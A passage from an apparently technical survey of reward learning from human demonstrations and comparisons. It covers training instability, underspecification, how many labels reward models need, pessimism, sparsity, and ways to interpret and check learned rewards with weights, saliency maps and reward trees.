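The factor $1/m$ in the formula also limits how much the reward can change. The paper's bound implies that moving the parameters a distance $R$ changes the reward of any input by at most $R/\sqrt{m}$. For a fixed $R$, this limit shrinks with width as fast as the error in the concavity result, so a wide network that stays near its starting point can hardly change its reward. The appendix defines the linearised reward with the more usual factor $1/\sqrt{m}$, which avoids this problem.

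The bound on the number of demonstrations also behaves oddly, falling with the square of the network's width, $m^2$. For a likelihood within 0.1 of the optimum with 95% confidence and $\gamma = 0.99$, it requires eight demonstrations at width 1,000 and less than one at width 10,000. These numbers can hardly reflect how many demonstrations a robot needs in practice.

The experiments used a different setting from the theory. The reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the policy trained for ten episodes between reward updates. The simulated robots had continuous actions, while the theory assumes a finite set. Given a single expert trajectory, the method scored 5,075 on a running task, against the expert's 5,098, and 4,920 on a four-legged walking task, against the expert's 5,926. The algorithm can work well with narrow networks, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

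### Three problems that look alike

Two training runs can produce different rewards because of underspecification, although people often blame local optima. Underspecification means that many different rewards fit the data equally well, so there may be nothing wrong with the optimisation. A run in a poor local optimum, by contrast, could have fitted the data better. The gradient can be zero in either case. It is zero for the inactive ReLU unit, where training is stuck, and also for the unit that switches on at speed 1.5 in the car example, where the loss is already as low as it can be.

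A separate problem is that training can become unstable when the reward and the policy change together. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) explains that researchers can avoid computing the partition function by using a saddle-point formulation. Training then updates the reward to score the expert above the current policy, and updates the policy to earn more reward.

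Even one linear weight can make this process unstable. Suppose a driver crosses a bridge on half of all trips. Let $\theta$ be the reward for crossing and $p$ the share of trips on which the agent crosses, and update both at once:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + 0.1\,(0.5 - p), \qquad p \leftarrow p + 0.1\,\theta$$

If the agent starts at $p = 0.6$ and $\theta = 0$, the reward falls below zero, the agent crosses less often, the reward rises again, and the cycle repeats. The distance from the solution, $\theta = 0$ and $p = 0.5$, grows by about 0.5% per step. If the program instead computes the entropy-regularised policy $p = \sigma(\theta)$ before each reward update, $\theta$ settles at zero from any start. Both cases use the same reward model and differ only in how the program handles the policy.

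Repeated runs can help tell the three problems apart:

| | Poor local optimum | Underspecification | Unstable joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Higher in some runs than in others | About the same in every run | Keeps changing within a run |
| Learned reward | Can differ even on the training data | Predicts the same answers but can differ elsewhere | Depends on when training stops |
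| Possible with a linear reward and a convex loss? | No | Yes | Yes |

### What repeated runs show

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) found disagreement between reward scores that poor optima can't explain. They trained a reward model based on the language model Gemma-2B on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze its hidden layers. On top of these they trained ten linear outputs, or heads, in parallel for half a pass through the data. Each head had 2,048 weights and its own Bradley–Terry loss. The heads' scores for the same response had a variance of 3 to 14. The score gap between the better and the worse response also varied across heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

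Each head's loss is convex, so none of them was stuck in a poor local optimum. The heads all trained on the same batches of data, so they probably disagreed because they started from different weights, although Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and random optimisation. The learning rate was so small that each weight could move by only about 0.01 over 2,060 steps, roughly the size of the random values at which such layers usually start. Much of the spread may therefore be left over from the start, and longer training might reduce it. The variances also don't show how often the heads would choose different responses, since heads that differ only in scale make the same choices.

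When the whole network trains, an average score can hide differences between runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports five training runs of a reward model with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Overall scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, varied by about 0.011, but scores on its "Ties" subset varied by 0.072. Five runs with the same seed varied by 0.008 on that subset, so the hardware accounts for little of the difference. The scores don't show whether some runs found worse optima or whether the training data was consistent with different answers on that subset.

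In IRL, scores also depend on how well the policy learned. In offline experiments by Zeng and colleagues with six seeds, a one-legged hopping robot scored 2,453 on one data set, with a spread of 717. That spread could come from the reward network, the policy or the learned model of the environment. Behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's actions and has no reward model, scored 4,472 on the running task with a spread of 2,836, so a large spread alone doesn't show that the reward is the cause.

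Similar scores across seeds don't prove that training succeeded either. On the four-legged task, Zhang and colleagues' three runs had a spread of only about 12 points, but their average was 17% below the expert's score.

There is some evidence that earlier joint methods are unstable. Adversarial IRL trains its reward as part of a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their results because it performed poorly even after extensive tuning, and note that other groups had similar trouble. These reports come from researchers promoting competing methods, but they fit Zeng and colleagues' view that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings.

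### What each remedy fixes

Restarting training from new random weights and keeping the run with the lowest loss helps avoid poor optima. Ten restarts of the single ReLU unit leave the same 1 in 1,024 chance of failure as one network with ten units. But when the data underspecify the reward, restarts produce several rewards with nearly equal losses, so picking the one with the lowest loss is close to picking at random.

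Extra width also makes training less likely to get stuck. But it gives the network more ways to fit the same answers, which can make underspecification worse if there is no penalty on the weights or other bias.

An ensemble keeps all the runs and uses their disagreement as a warning. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among three responses, where the worst response had a high but very uncertain reward estimate. A policy that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random, compared with 0.15% for a policy that took it into account. The simulation assumes the errors are independent and their sizes are known. Heads that share one frozen network also share its mistakes, so disagreement between the heads won't reveal those mistakes.

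Pretraining gives the network useful hidden units before training on human judgements begins, so that training has less to change. Freezing those units and fitting only a linear output makes the loss convex again. This doesn't resolve underspecification, since the pretrained features and the fitting procedure still determine how the reward extends to cases that people never judged. Collecting new comparisons about those cases addresses the problem directly. The remedy for unstable joint training is to slow the reward updates or give the policy more steps between them, as Zhang and colleagues did by running ten episodes per reward update.

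## How much data each form needs

Each comparison takes a person's time, so it matters how many a reward model needs. The number is easiest to work out for a linear reward whose features are already given.

### Known features

Suppose the true reward is $w^* \cdot \varphi(s)$ with $d$ known features, and people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Because the loss is convex, a program can find the maximum-likelihood weights $\hat w$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound their error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

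$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w^*)\cdot x_j\big)^2 \;\le\; C^2\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{c^2\, n}$$

As before, $x_j$ is the chosen clip's features minus the rejected clip's in answer $j$. The left side is therefore the average squared error in the reward gaps between the clips that people compared. On the right, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a constant that the paper does not specify. The term $\log(1/\delta)$ grows with the confidence level required and is about 3.0 for 95%.

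The quantity $c$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, where $p$ is the probability of an answer. It is small when some pairs have very unequal rewards. People nearly always choose the same option in such a pair, so their answers show that the gap in reward is large but not how large. If no gap exceeds 1, $1/c^2$ is about 26. If gaps can reach 5, it is about 23,000, although this figure is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every pair had the largest gap.

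Since $C$ is unknown, the bound gives only ratios. Its numerator is 8 for 5 features and 503 for 500, so the same guarantee takes about 63 times as many comparisons with 500 features. For absolute numbers, a standard large-sample approximation puts the average squared error at about $d/(n\,p(1-p))$, or $4d/n$ if most answers are close to coin flips. A typical error of 0.2, which would turn a true 50% into a prediction of 55%, means $4d/n = 0.04$. That takes 100 comparisons per feature, or 500 comparisons for 5 features and 50,000 for 500. At the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured, 500 comparisons take about half an hour and 50,000 take 42 to 69 hours.

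By the same arithmetic, the 96 raw state variables of the insulin simulator would need about 9,600 comparisons. More comparisons would not remove the error that arises because the reward is not linear in those variables.

A better fitting method can't in general remove the dependence on the number of features, $d$. Zhu and colleagues construct features for which every method, on some linear reward, produces a policy that falls short of the best one by at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Their result requires more than six features and a large enough $n$.

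The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of answer collected. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, which OpenAI treated as separate for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback. Zhu and colleagues show that fitting the whole ranking with one likelihood is more efficient when there is enough data. In their simulations with three features, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than for rankings of four.

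For demonstrations, they derive what they describe as the first such bound for maximum-entropy IRL, but it is very loose because it contains the square of the number of possible trajectories. With two actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 trajectories, so this term multiplies the amount of data required by about a million. They suggest that treating a demonstration as many pairwise comparisons could tighten the bound.

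### Directions the data cover

The left side of the bound averages only over the pairs that people compared. If those pairs never differ in some direction, an error in that direction adds nothing to the average, however large it is, as with redundant features. A reward model can therefore be accurate on its data and still mislead an agent whose options differ in that direction.

Suppose an agent chooses among three routes, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. People have compared A with B a thousand times and C with B once. There is a 27% chance that C won its only comparison. If it did, maximum likelihood sets C's reward as high as the limit on the weights allows. If that limit is high enough, the agent picks C and loses 2 compared with A. The expected loss is therefore at least $0.27 \times 2 = 0.54$, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues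 prove a similar result for a linear reward with four options, where the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for any number of comparisons.

Their remedy is pessimism: the agent judges each policy by the lowest return that is still plausible given the data. In formula,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w \cdot (\bar\varphi_\pi - v) \;-\; f \sqrt{(\bar\varphi_\pi - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\bar\varphi_\pi - v)}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top$$

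where $\bar\varphi_\pi$ is the policy's average features, $v$ is a reference point, and $f$ is the square root of the error bound. The square-root term is large in directions in which the compared clips rarely differed. (If they never differed in some direction, a small constant added to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ keeps the inverse finite.) With B as the reference, the penalty on C is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times the penalty on A, so the agent takes A unless C's estimated lead is enormous.

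The reference point matters because comparisons only provide information about differences between options. Suppose two options have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature never differs, so its weight stays unknown. Without a reference, the penalty on the first option could be arbitrarily large, even though that weight can't affect the choice between the two. Subtracting $v = (1,0)$ from both feature vectors cancels the first feature and removes its weight from the penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

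With pessimism, the agent's shortfall depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the data need not cover other policies. If the data do not cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds relative to any policy they do cover. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic agent's loss shrank as data accumulated, while the ordinary agent's did not, even though both used the same estimated weights.

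Pessimism also has a drawback, because a pessimistic agent would never have found out if C had been the best route. A program that can still ask questions does better to request comparisons between the clips whose difference in features the data cover least. The penalty is hard to compute for neural rewards, but Zhu and colleagues argue that the usual practice of keeping a language model close to its original behaviour during training serves a similar purpose.

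### When few features matter

Of 500 features, perhaps only five affect what people choose. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, analyse rewards in which at most $k$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero. The best achievable average squared error is then of order

$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{d}{n}$$

For $k = 5$ and $d = 500$, the numerator falls from 500 to 23. Ignoring constants, this means about 22 times fewer comparisons than when weighting all 500 features, but still almost five times as many as when the five relevant features are already known.

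One method that reaches this rate fits every possible set of five features and keeps the best, but there are about 255 billion such sets. The practical alternative adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to the loss. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, keeps the loss convex and doesn't require knowing $k$. With this penalty, the squared error is of order $k \log d / n$ if the relevant features are not too strongly correlated with the others. Two features that always agree in the data violate this condition. The guarantee then weakens to order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, and halving the guaranteed squared error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much.

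These rates describe how the need for data grows, but they are a poor guide to absolute numbers. In the 500-feature example, the constants that Yao and colleagues give for the exhaustive search imply that guaranteeing a squared error of 0.04 with 95% confidence takes more than 800,000 comparisons. This assumes that weights and feature differences have length at most 1. The large-sample approximation needed 50,000 comparisons without any sparsity.

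Their experiments show that less data is needed. In simulations with 100 features, the penalty reduced the error most when few features mattered and comparisons were scarce. They then trained reward models on language-model responses, using two data sets, rm-static, which has 76,300 human comparisons, and SHP. First they trained all layers of two models, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, on rm-static and penalised only the final layer. Accuracy rose by 0.9% for both. This is the peak of a curve fitted to results at many penalty strengths, so it may slightly overstate the gain, but a wide range of strengths gave higher accuracy than no penalty.

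The penalty gave a larger gain, at least 3%, when only the 2,048 weights of Llama's final layer were fitted and the other layers were frozen. It kept about 4.5% of those weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons from rm-static, and 7.5% (about 154) with 3,200. The number of useful weights, $k$, was therefore not fixed, partly because the penalty weakens as the data grow. The baseline was also easy to beat, because it had no penalty and, with 800 comparisons, more weights than answers. An ordinary penalty on squared weights might have captured some of the same gain.

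### Finding the features as well

A neural network has to find its features as well as weight them. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, study the cost of this in a very simple case, where the reward depends on a single hidden direction:

$$r^*(x) = g(\theta^* \cdot x)$$

The state $x$ consists of $d$ independent standard normal variables, $\theta^*$ is an unknown unit vector, and $g$ is a polynomial with an upper limit. For example, a reward for keeping one combination of many sensor readings near a target has this form. The learner observes noisy reward values, not comparisons.

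Each hidden unit starts in a random direction, whose overlap with $\theta^*$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.045 for $d = 500$ variables. Early in training, the push towards $\theta^*$ is proportional to the overlap raised to the power $p-1$, where $p$ depends on the shape of $g$. If $p = 1$, the push doesn't depend on the overlap, so it is present from the start. If $p = 4$, the push is proportional to the cube of 0.045, about 0.0001, and is easily lost in the noise.

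The exponent $p$ is the degree of the first polynomial in the sequence $u$, $u^2-1$, $u^3-3u$, $u^4-6u^2+3$ and so on that correlates with $g(u)$, where $u = \theta^* \cdot x$. These are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when $u$ is standard normal. For $g(u) = -(u-1)^2$, $p$ is 1. For $g(u) = -u^2$, it is 2, because the reward is the same at $u$ and $-u$ and so can't correlate with $u$. For $g(u) = -(u^4-6u^2+3)$, it is 4.

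Transforming the labels can lower the exponent. The square of the last example does correlate with $u^2-1$, so a learner that used squared rewards would have $p = 2$ instead of 4. Higuchi and colleagues weight each sample by $e^{y/\eta}$, where $y$ is the observed reward and $\eta$ is a temperature. The power series of this exponential contains every power of $y$, so the weighting has the same effect as long as $\eta$ is not too small. If $\eta$ is too small, a few misleading high-reward samples dominate the training.

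The lowest exponent that any transformation of the reward can reach is called the generative exponent. With $p$ now standing for that number, their theorem states that a constant fraction of the hidden units find the direction after a number of samples that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

$$d^{\max(p-1,\;1)}$$

With 500 variables, $p = 4$ would give 125 million and $p = 2$ gives 500, before constants. But $p$ can't exceed 2 for the rewards in this analysis. A polynomial with an upper limit gives very low rewards only when $u$ is far from zero, so a yes/no test for a very low reward correlates with $u^2-1$. In this idealised case, the amount of data needed to find the direction therefore grows about linearly with the number of variables, as it does when fitting a linear reward to the same inputs, and the learned reward can peak at an intermediate value.

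The network must still learn the curve $g$. Higuchi and colleagues freeze the hidden units and fit the output weights on fresh samples. Their bound on the sampling error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. The bound also depends on how hard the agent optimises, because a lower temperature concentrates the policy on states with high predicted reward, where errors do the most damage. For a reward with an ordinary rounded peak, halving the temperature at which the agent uses the reward multiplies the required samples by about 45, even if coverage does not get worse.

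Real state variables are rarely independent and Gaussian, and rewards usually depend on more than one direction. The sample counts are also probably too low for comparisons, because a comparison conveys at most one bit and a noisy rating can convey more.

### Rates for deep Bradley–Terry models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also use comparisons but do not assume a hidden direction. They first explain why language-model rewards need inputs that generalise. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models, collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, enough to give each model its own score. Scoring $N$ items separately takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but reward-model data typically compare each response only once, which gives $N/2$. That is too few to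 score every response separately, so the model must predict the reward from an embedding, the vector of activations by which a trained language model represents the text.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on fixed embeddings with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts people's choices more accurately as the number of comparisons grows. They also prove that it recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, over most of the embedding space. They assume that the reward is smooth and that training ends close to the global minimum of the loss.

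Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, derive a rate for the squared error of the reward itself. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

$$n^{-q/(d+2q)}$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and $q$ measures smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate the reward. For $q = 2$ and 5 inputs, halving the squared error takes about 23 times as many comparisons. For 500 inputs it takes $2^{252}$ times as many, a number with 76 digits. A correctly specified linear reward needs twice as many in both cases.

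Networks learn useful rewards from thousands of comparisons with hundreds or thousands of inputs, so those rewards must have more structure than smoothness. The experiments of Luo and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons with 10 inputs, and many different widths and depths came close to the lowest loss of reward. Their true reward was a sine wave along one weighted sum of the sines of the inputs. Since the sine is nearly straight over the range they used, the reward came close to depending on a single unknown weighted sum of the inputs themselves, which makes it much easier to learn than the general rate allows for.

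### Which pairs to compare

Luo and colleagues also ask how much clear preferences help. They measure regret, here the reward lost by choosing the option that the model ranks first instead of the truly best one. The parameter $\alpha$ runs from 0, where many choices may be close, to 1, where the best option always wins clearly. They bound the regret by a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, which rises from 1/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ increases. But the reward lost by a wrong choice is at most the sum of the reward errors on the two options, so the regret is always at most of the order of the square root of the squared error. The new bound improves on this only when $\alpha$ exceeds ½.

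In their simulations, regret rose as they replaced more of the training answers with near coin flips. Sun and colleagues, however, recommend comparing items with fairly similar rewards, because very lopsided answers give little information about the size of the gap. Both are right up to a point, since a comparison is least informative when the rewards are nearly equal or very far apart. For a reward with one feature, the information a comparison gives about the weight is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference in that feature. This product is largest when the reward gap is about 2.4, where people choose the higher-reward item 92% of the time.

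When one language model writes both responses to a prompt, their rewards are often too close for annotators to reliably pick the better one. Sun and colleagues calculate that if the rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, annotators pick the better response only 67% of the time, compared with 84% at variance 10. They therefore propose comparing responses to different prompts, which on average differ more in reward. This makes the choices more reliable in Sun and colleagues' model of annotators, though people may find it odd to compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a poem.

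### Label counts in published studies

Theory gives growth rates, so it helps to see how many labels people have actually used.

| Study | Reward | Task | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Linear in raw inputs, or Gaussian process | Robot mini-golf | 15 comparisons per person |
| Abbeel and Ng | Linear, 15 hand-designed features | Simulated driving | 2 minutes of driving per style |
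| Finn and colleagues | Neural | Simulated robots | A few dozen demonstrations |
| Christiano and colleagues | Neural | Simulated robots | 700 comparisons per task |
| Christiano and colleagues | Neural, from video frames | Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game |
| Luo and colleagues | Neural, 10 inputs | Synthetic choices | 16,384 simulated comparisons |
| Yao and colleagues | Linear, 2,048 frozen network outputs | Language-model responses | 800 and 3,200 comparisons, among other sizes |
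| Banerjee and colleagues | Neural | Language-model responses | About 50,000 comparisons |
| Yao and colleagues | Neural | Language-model responses | Data set of 76,300 comparisons |

The linear rewards used fewer labels, but their tasks were also easier. Judging a golf shot takes only two inputs, while judging an essay takes some understanding of language. The labels also differ, since two minutes of driving contain many decisions and a comparison contains one. The mini-golf study needed only 15 answers partly because a program chose each question for how informative the answer would be. Most importantly, these figures show how many labels researchers used, and few researchers tested how many would have been enough.

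A reward model's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how many labels it needs. The networks that Christiano and colleagues trained for simulated robots had over 4,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone. At 100 comparisons per weight, they would have needed over 400,000 comparisons instead of 700. Because the true rewards were simple polynomials, the networks had much less to learn than their size suggests.

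### Asking which feature mattered

A person who compares two clips usually knows why one was better, but a plain comparison doesn't record the reason. In the earlier example of metres travelled and near misses, choosing clip $B$ shows only that $30w_1 + 2w_2$ is probably negative. If the person adds that they chose it because of the near misses, the program also learns that $w_2$ is negative and that $2w_2$ outweighs $30w_1$.

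Asking people which feature explains their choice helps more when there are more features. There are about 255 billion ways to choose 5 features from 500, so identifying the 5 that matter takes about 38 bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so a program needs at least 38 comparisons, even if every question is ideal and every answer is correct. Naming one of 500 features provides up to 9 bits, so five well-chosen explanations could be enough. With only five features in total, naming one provides at most 2.3 bits, so asking for reasons saves less.

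*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds such feature queries to comparisons and chooses them actively. In simulation and with real users, the robot learned what people wanted faster than from comparisons alone. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asks people which example they prefer and which of its features they prefer, and also reports accurate rewards from fewer comparisons. Its name comes from pragmatics, the study of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. For example, someone who explains a choice by pointing to near misses also hints that the colour of the car was irrelevant.

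When a person gives feedback by pointing to a feature as the reason for a choice, the person and the program both need a name for that feature. Hand-designed features usually qualify, and so do some raw state variables, such as speed, but a neural network's hidden units generally don't.

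## Reading and checking a learned reward

Named features also let a person check whether a reward's trade-offs are acceptable before an agent optimises it. In a linear reward, the ratio of two weights gives the amount of one feature that offsets one unit of the other. If a driving reward has weights of 0.02 per metre travelled and −0.5 per near miss, one near miss cancels the reward for 25 metres of travel.

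### Reading weights

The size of a weight depends on the feature's unit, so weights alone don't show which feature affects the reward more. In the example above, the weight on near misses is 25 times as large as the weight on metres. Yet if two clips differ by 200 metres and one near miss, distance changes the reward by 4 and the near miss by only 0.5. Comparing the influence of two features requires multiplying each weight by the amount its feature varies.

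Correlated features are harder to read, because they can share or swap weight. Hard braking usually comes with high jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Suppose a passenger dislikes both, with a true weight of −0.2 on each, in units that give the difference between two clips a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that these two differences have a correlation of $\rho = 0.98$ across the clips. After $n$ = 2,500 comparisons, the standard errors are roughly

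$$\text{SE}(w_1) \approx \sqrt{\frac{4}{n(1-\rho^2)}} \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{SE}(w_1 + w_2) \approx \sqrt{\frac{8}{n(1+\rho)}} \approx 0.04$$

The answers therefore determine the sum of the weights well, at −0.40 ± 0.04, but each separate weight only as −0.2 ± 0.2. About one fit in six would give jerk a positive weight. All three fits below are compatible with such data:

| Weight on braking | Weight on jerk | Chance of choosing a clip with 3 more units of both | Chance of choosing a clip with 3 more units of jerk only |
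|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | 23% | 35% |
| −0.4 | 0 | 23% | 50% |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | 23% | 57% |

Someone who read only the last row would conclude that passengers enjoy jerk. With the Bayesian version of the fit, a reader can avoid this mistake by checking how the uncertainties in the two weights are related, as well as their most likely values. A weight can also reflect the effect of a feature that the designer left out.

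A feature's name can also mislead readers about what a reward encourages. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) uses a feature called "closing speed" that is negative when two aircraft approach each other. One of the paper's test rewards gives this feature a weight of −0.05, so the reward encourages approaching, although a reader going by the name would think it discourages approaching.

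The weights of a raw linear reward are just as easy to list, but often nobody can judge them. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) simulates a robot arm that scratches a person's itch. The reward takes 42 numbers as input, including seven joint angles. The person with the itch has no opinion about the fifth joint, so they can't say whether a weight of 0.3 on its angle is right. A zero weight also doesn't always mean that the person is indifferent to a variable. In the car example, speed got a weight of zero although the person cared about it.

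How well people understand a linear reward is an empirical question. According to *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024), Sanneman and Shah tested how effective simple explanations of linear rewards are and how much mental effort they take.

### Looking inside a network

A person can't read a network's weights in this way. The nearest equivalent is a saliency map, which shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each input. This gradient is $w$ everywhere for a linear reward, but it changes from state to state for a network, so a map describes only how the reward responds to small changes near one state. With images, researchers can instead blur one region at a time and record how much the reward changes.

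Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used both methods to form hypotheses, then tested these on inputs they had edited by hand. They trained their networks on the true reward values, which should be easier than learning from human choices. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal block in a small grid, and the true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block. The network received pictures from before and after each move, but the saliency map showed that it used almost only the second. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it. When they deleted the goal from the picture, the network output about 1. When the picture had two goals and the agent reached one, the network output about 0.

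In the Atari game Seaquest, the reward network unexpectedly relied mainly on the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, and the network tracked the ball instead.

These faults did less damage than the maps suggested. In a new grid with two goals, the learned reward was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. The goals still had the highest reward, and the resulting policy did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The same reward would fail badly if the agent could reach an object that removed all the goals. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat every change in output as equally important. Doubling all rewards changes every output but not the agent's behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the two best states changes the outputs only slightly but can alter the policy.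 In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) partly address this problem by converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent one before plotting it.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) used ten open reward models, of the kind used to train language models, to score every possible one-token response to value-laden prompts. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, their scores depended on how the prompt framed the question, and they overvalued common tokens. Some of the models showed biases towards certain identity groups. This method needs no access to the network's internals, but one-token responses are unlike the long answers these models usually score.

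Other researchers look at a reward model's internal activations. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) groups them into clusters that correspond to dimensions of preference, and *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find safety-related features.

These models usually end in a linear head, which computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$. Since $h$ is the sum of what each component of the network adds, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component, much as a linear reward splits into one per feature. But these contributions may not show how much the score depends on each component. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared them with a causal test, which replaces a component's activations on the preferred response with its activations on the rejected one and measures how much the score changes. In one helpfulness example, the last layer made the largest contribution (5.6), but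 the first layer had the largest causal effect (30.3). Over 64 components, the average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. This evidence is weak because it covers only one pair of responses for each of three quality dimensions. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that later layers depend on what the early ones compute, while other components can compensate for the loss of a late one.

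Explanations in words need testing too. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model which behaviour made one response score higher than another, then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls. Across three reward models, 35–38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed, compared with 38–48% of those from explainers trained on the results of such tests.

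### Reward trees

A decision tree is a compromise between a weighted sum and a neural network. It puts each state through a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives the same reward to all states that reach the same leaf. A tree can represent thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum of the same inputs can't, and a person can still follow the questions.

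Bewley and colleagues compared reward trees with neural rewards on three simulated fast-jet tasks. The jet had to turn and follow another aircraft, chase one that moved erratically, or approach a runway. After consulting engineers, they defined 30 features. Simulated evaluators answered 1,000 comparisons per run according to a hidden reward that used some of these features.

The program first estimates a score for each flight from the comparisons. It then adds one question at a time to the tree, choosing the question that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted, and finally prunes questions that contribute little. Each time step gets a value equal to its flight's score divided by the flight's length, and a leaf's reward is the average value of the time steps that fall into it.

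The table shows the median regret over ten runs, as a share of the gap between a random policy and one with direct access to the true reward. Zero means the learned reward worked as well as the true one.

| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Trees with only about 20 leaves performed almost as well as the networks. They did worst on the follow task, where the true reward is exactly linear in three of the 30 features, because a tree has to approximate each constant slope with steps. A linear reward could have fitted this task perfectly, but the study didn't include one. Trees and networks both coped well with imperfect evaluators until about 20% of the answers were wrong.

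A reader can see what one 17-leaf tree for the chasing task learned and what it got wrong. The true reward favoured staying 20 units from the other aircraft and heavily penalised altitudes below 50. The tree included the altitude threshold and gave states below it a low reward. But the smallest distance in any of its questions was 43.3, so it had not learned the ideal distance. It also used several features absent from the true reward. One leaf gave a high reward to a state more than 73 units from the other aircraft. Bewley and colleagues traced this to a single time step from a good flight, which received the whole flight's average because it was the only one in the leaf.

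These trees need hand-defined features. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) trains trees that also work on images. Each question becomes a weighted sum of the inputs, and the logistic function turns that sum into a probability of going left, so backpropagation can train the whole tree. The reward can be the average of all the leaves' values, weighted by their probabilities, or the value of the most likely leaf, but only the second can be traced to a few decisions.

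They tested this on CartPole, in which a cart must keep a pole upright without leaving its track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, and the questions in the learned tree depended mostly on the pole's angle. Agents trained on the tree's reward scored 191 to 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. When they started near the end of the track, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for an agent trained on the true reward. An agent trained on a neural reward also failed there, scoring 21.

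Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the usual test of the policy doesn't reveal it. They already knew about the gap in the data, so the experiment shows that the fault is visible in the tree, but not that a reader unaware of the gap would notice it. The Atari game Beam Rider gives a stronger example. There, the tree gave low reward to frames in which an enemy ship had just exploded. Kalra and Brown found that the yellow flash of an explosion also appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the trees hid at the side of the screen and never fired, and so did agents trained on a neural reward.

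Deeper trees are harder to read. Kalra and Brown found it hard to tell how a tree with four levels of questions worked when they used it on a grid of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. That tree reached 97.3% of the best possible return when it averaged over its leaves and 92.9% when it used only the most likely leaf, compared with 97.7% for a neural reward. On the two Atari games, the trees' typical scores were well below those of the neural reward.

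### Accurate predictions, bad policies

Researchers usually check a reward model by testing whether it predicts comparisons it hasn't seen. Tien and colleagues show that passing this test can guarantee little. They generated trajectories by adding different amounts of randomness to an expert policy, and labelled every pair using a known true reward. They then trained a network with two hidden layers on 52,326 comparisons, and trained an agent to optimise the learned reward.

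| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

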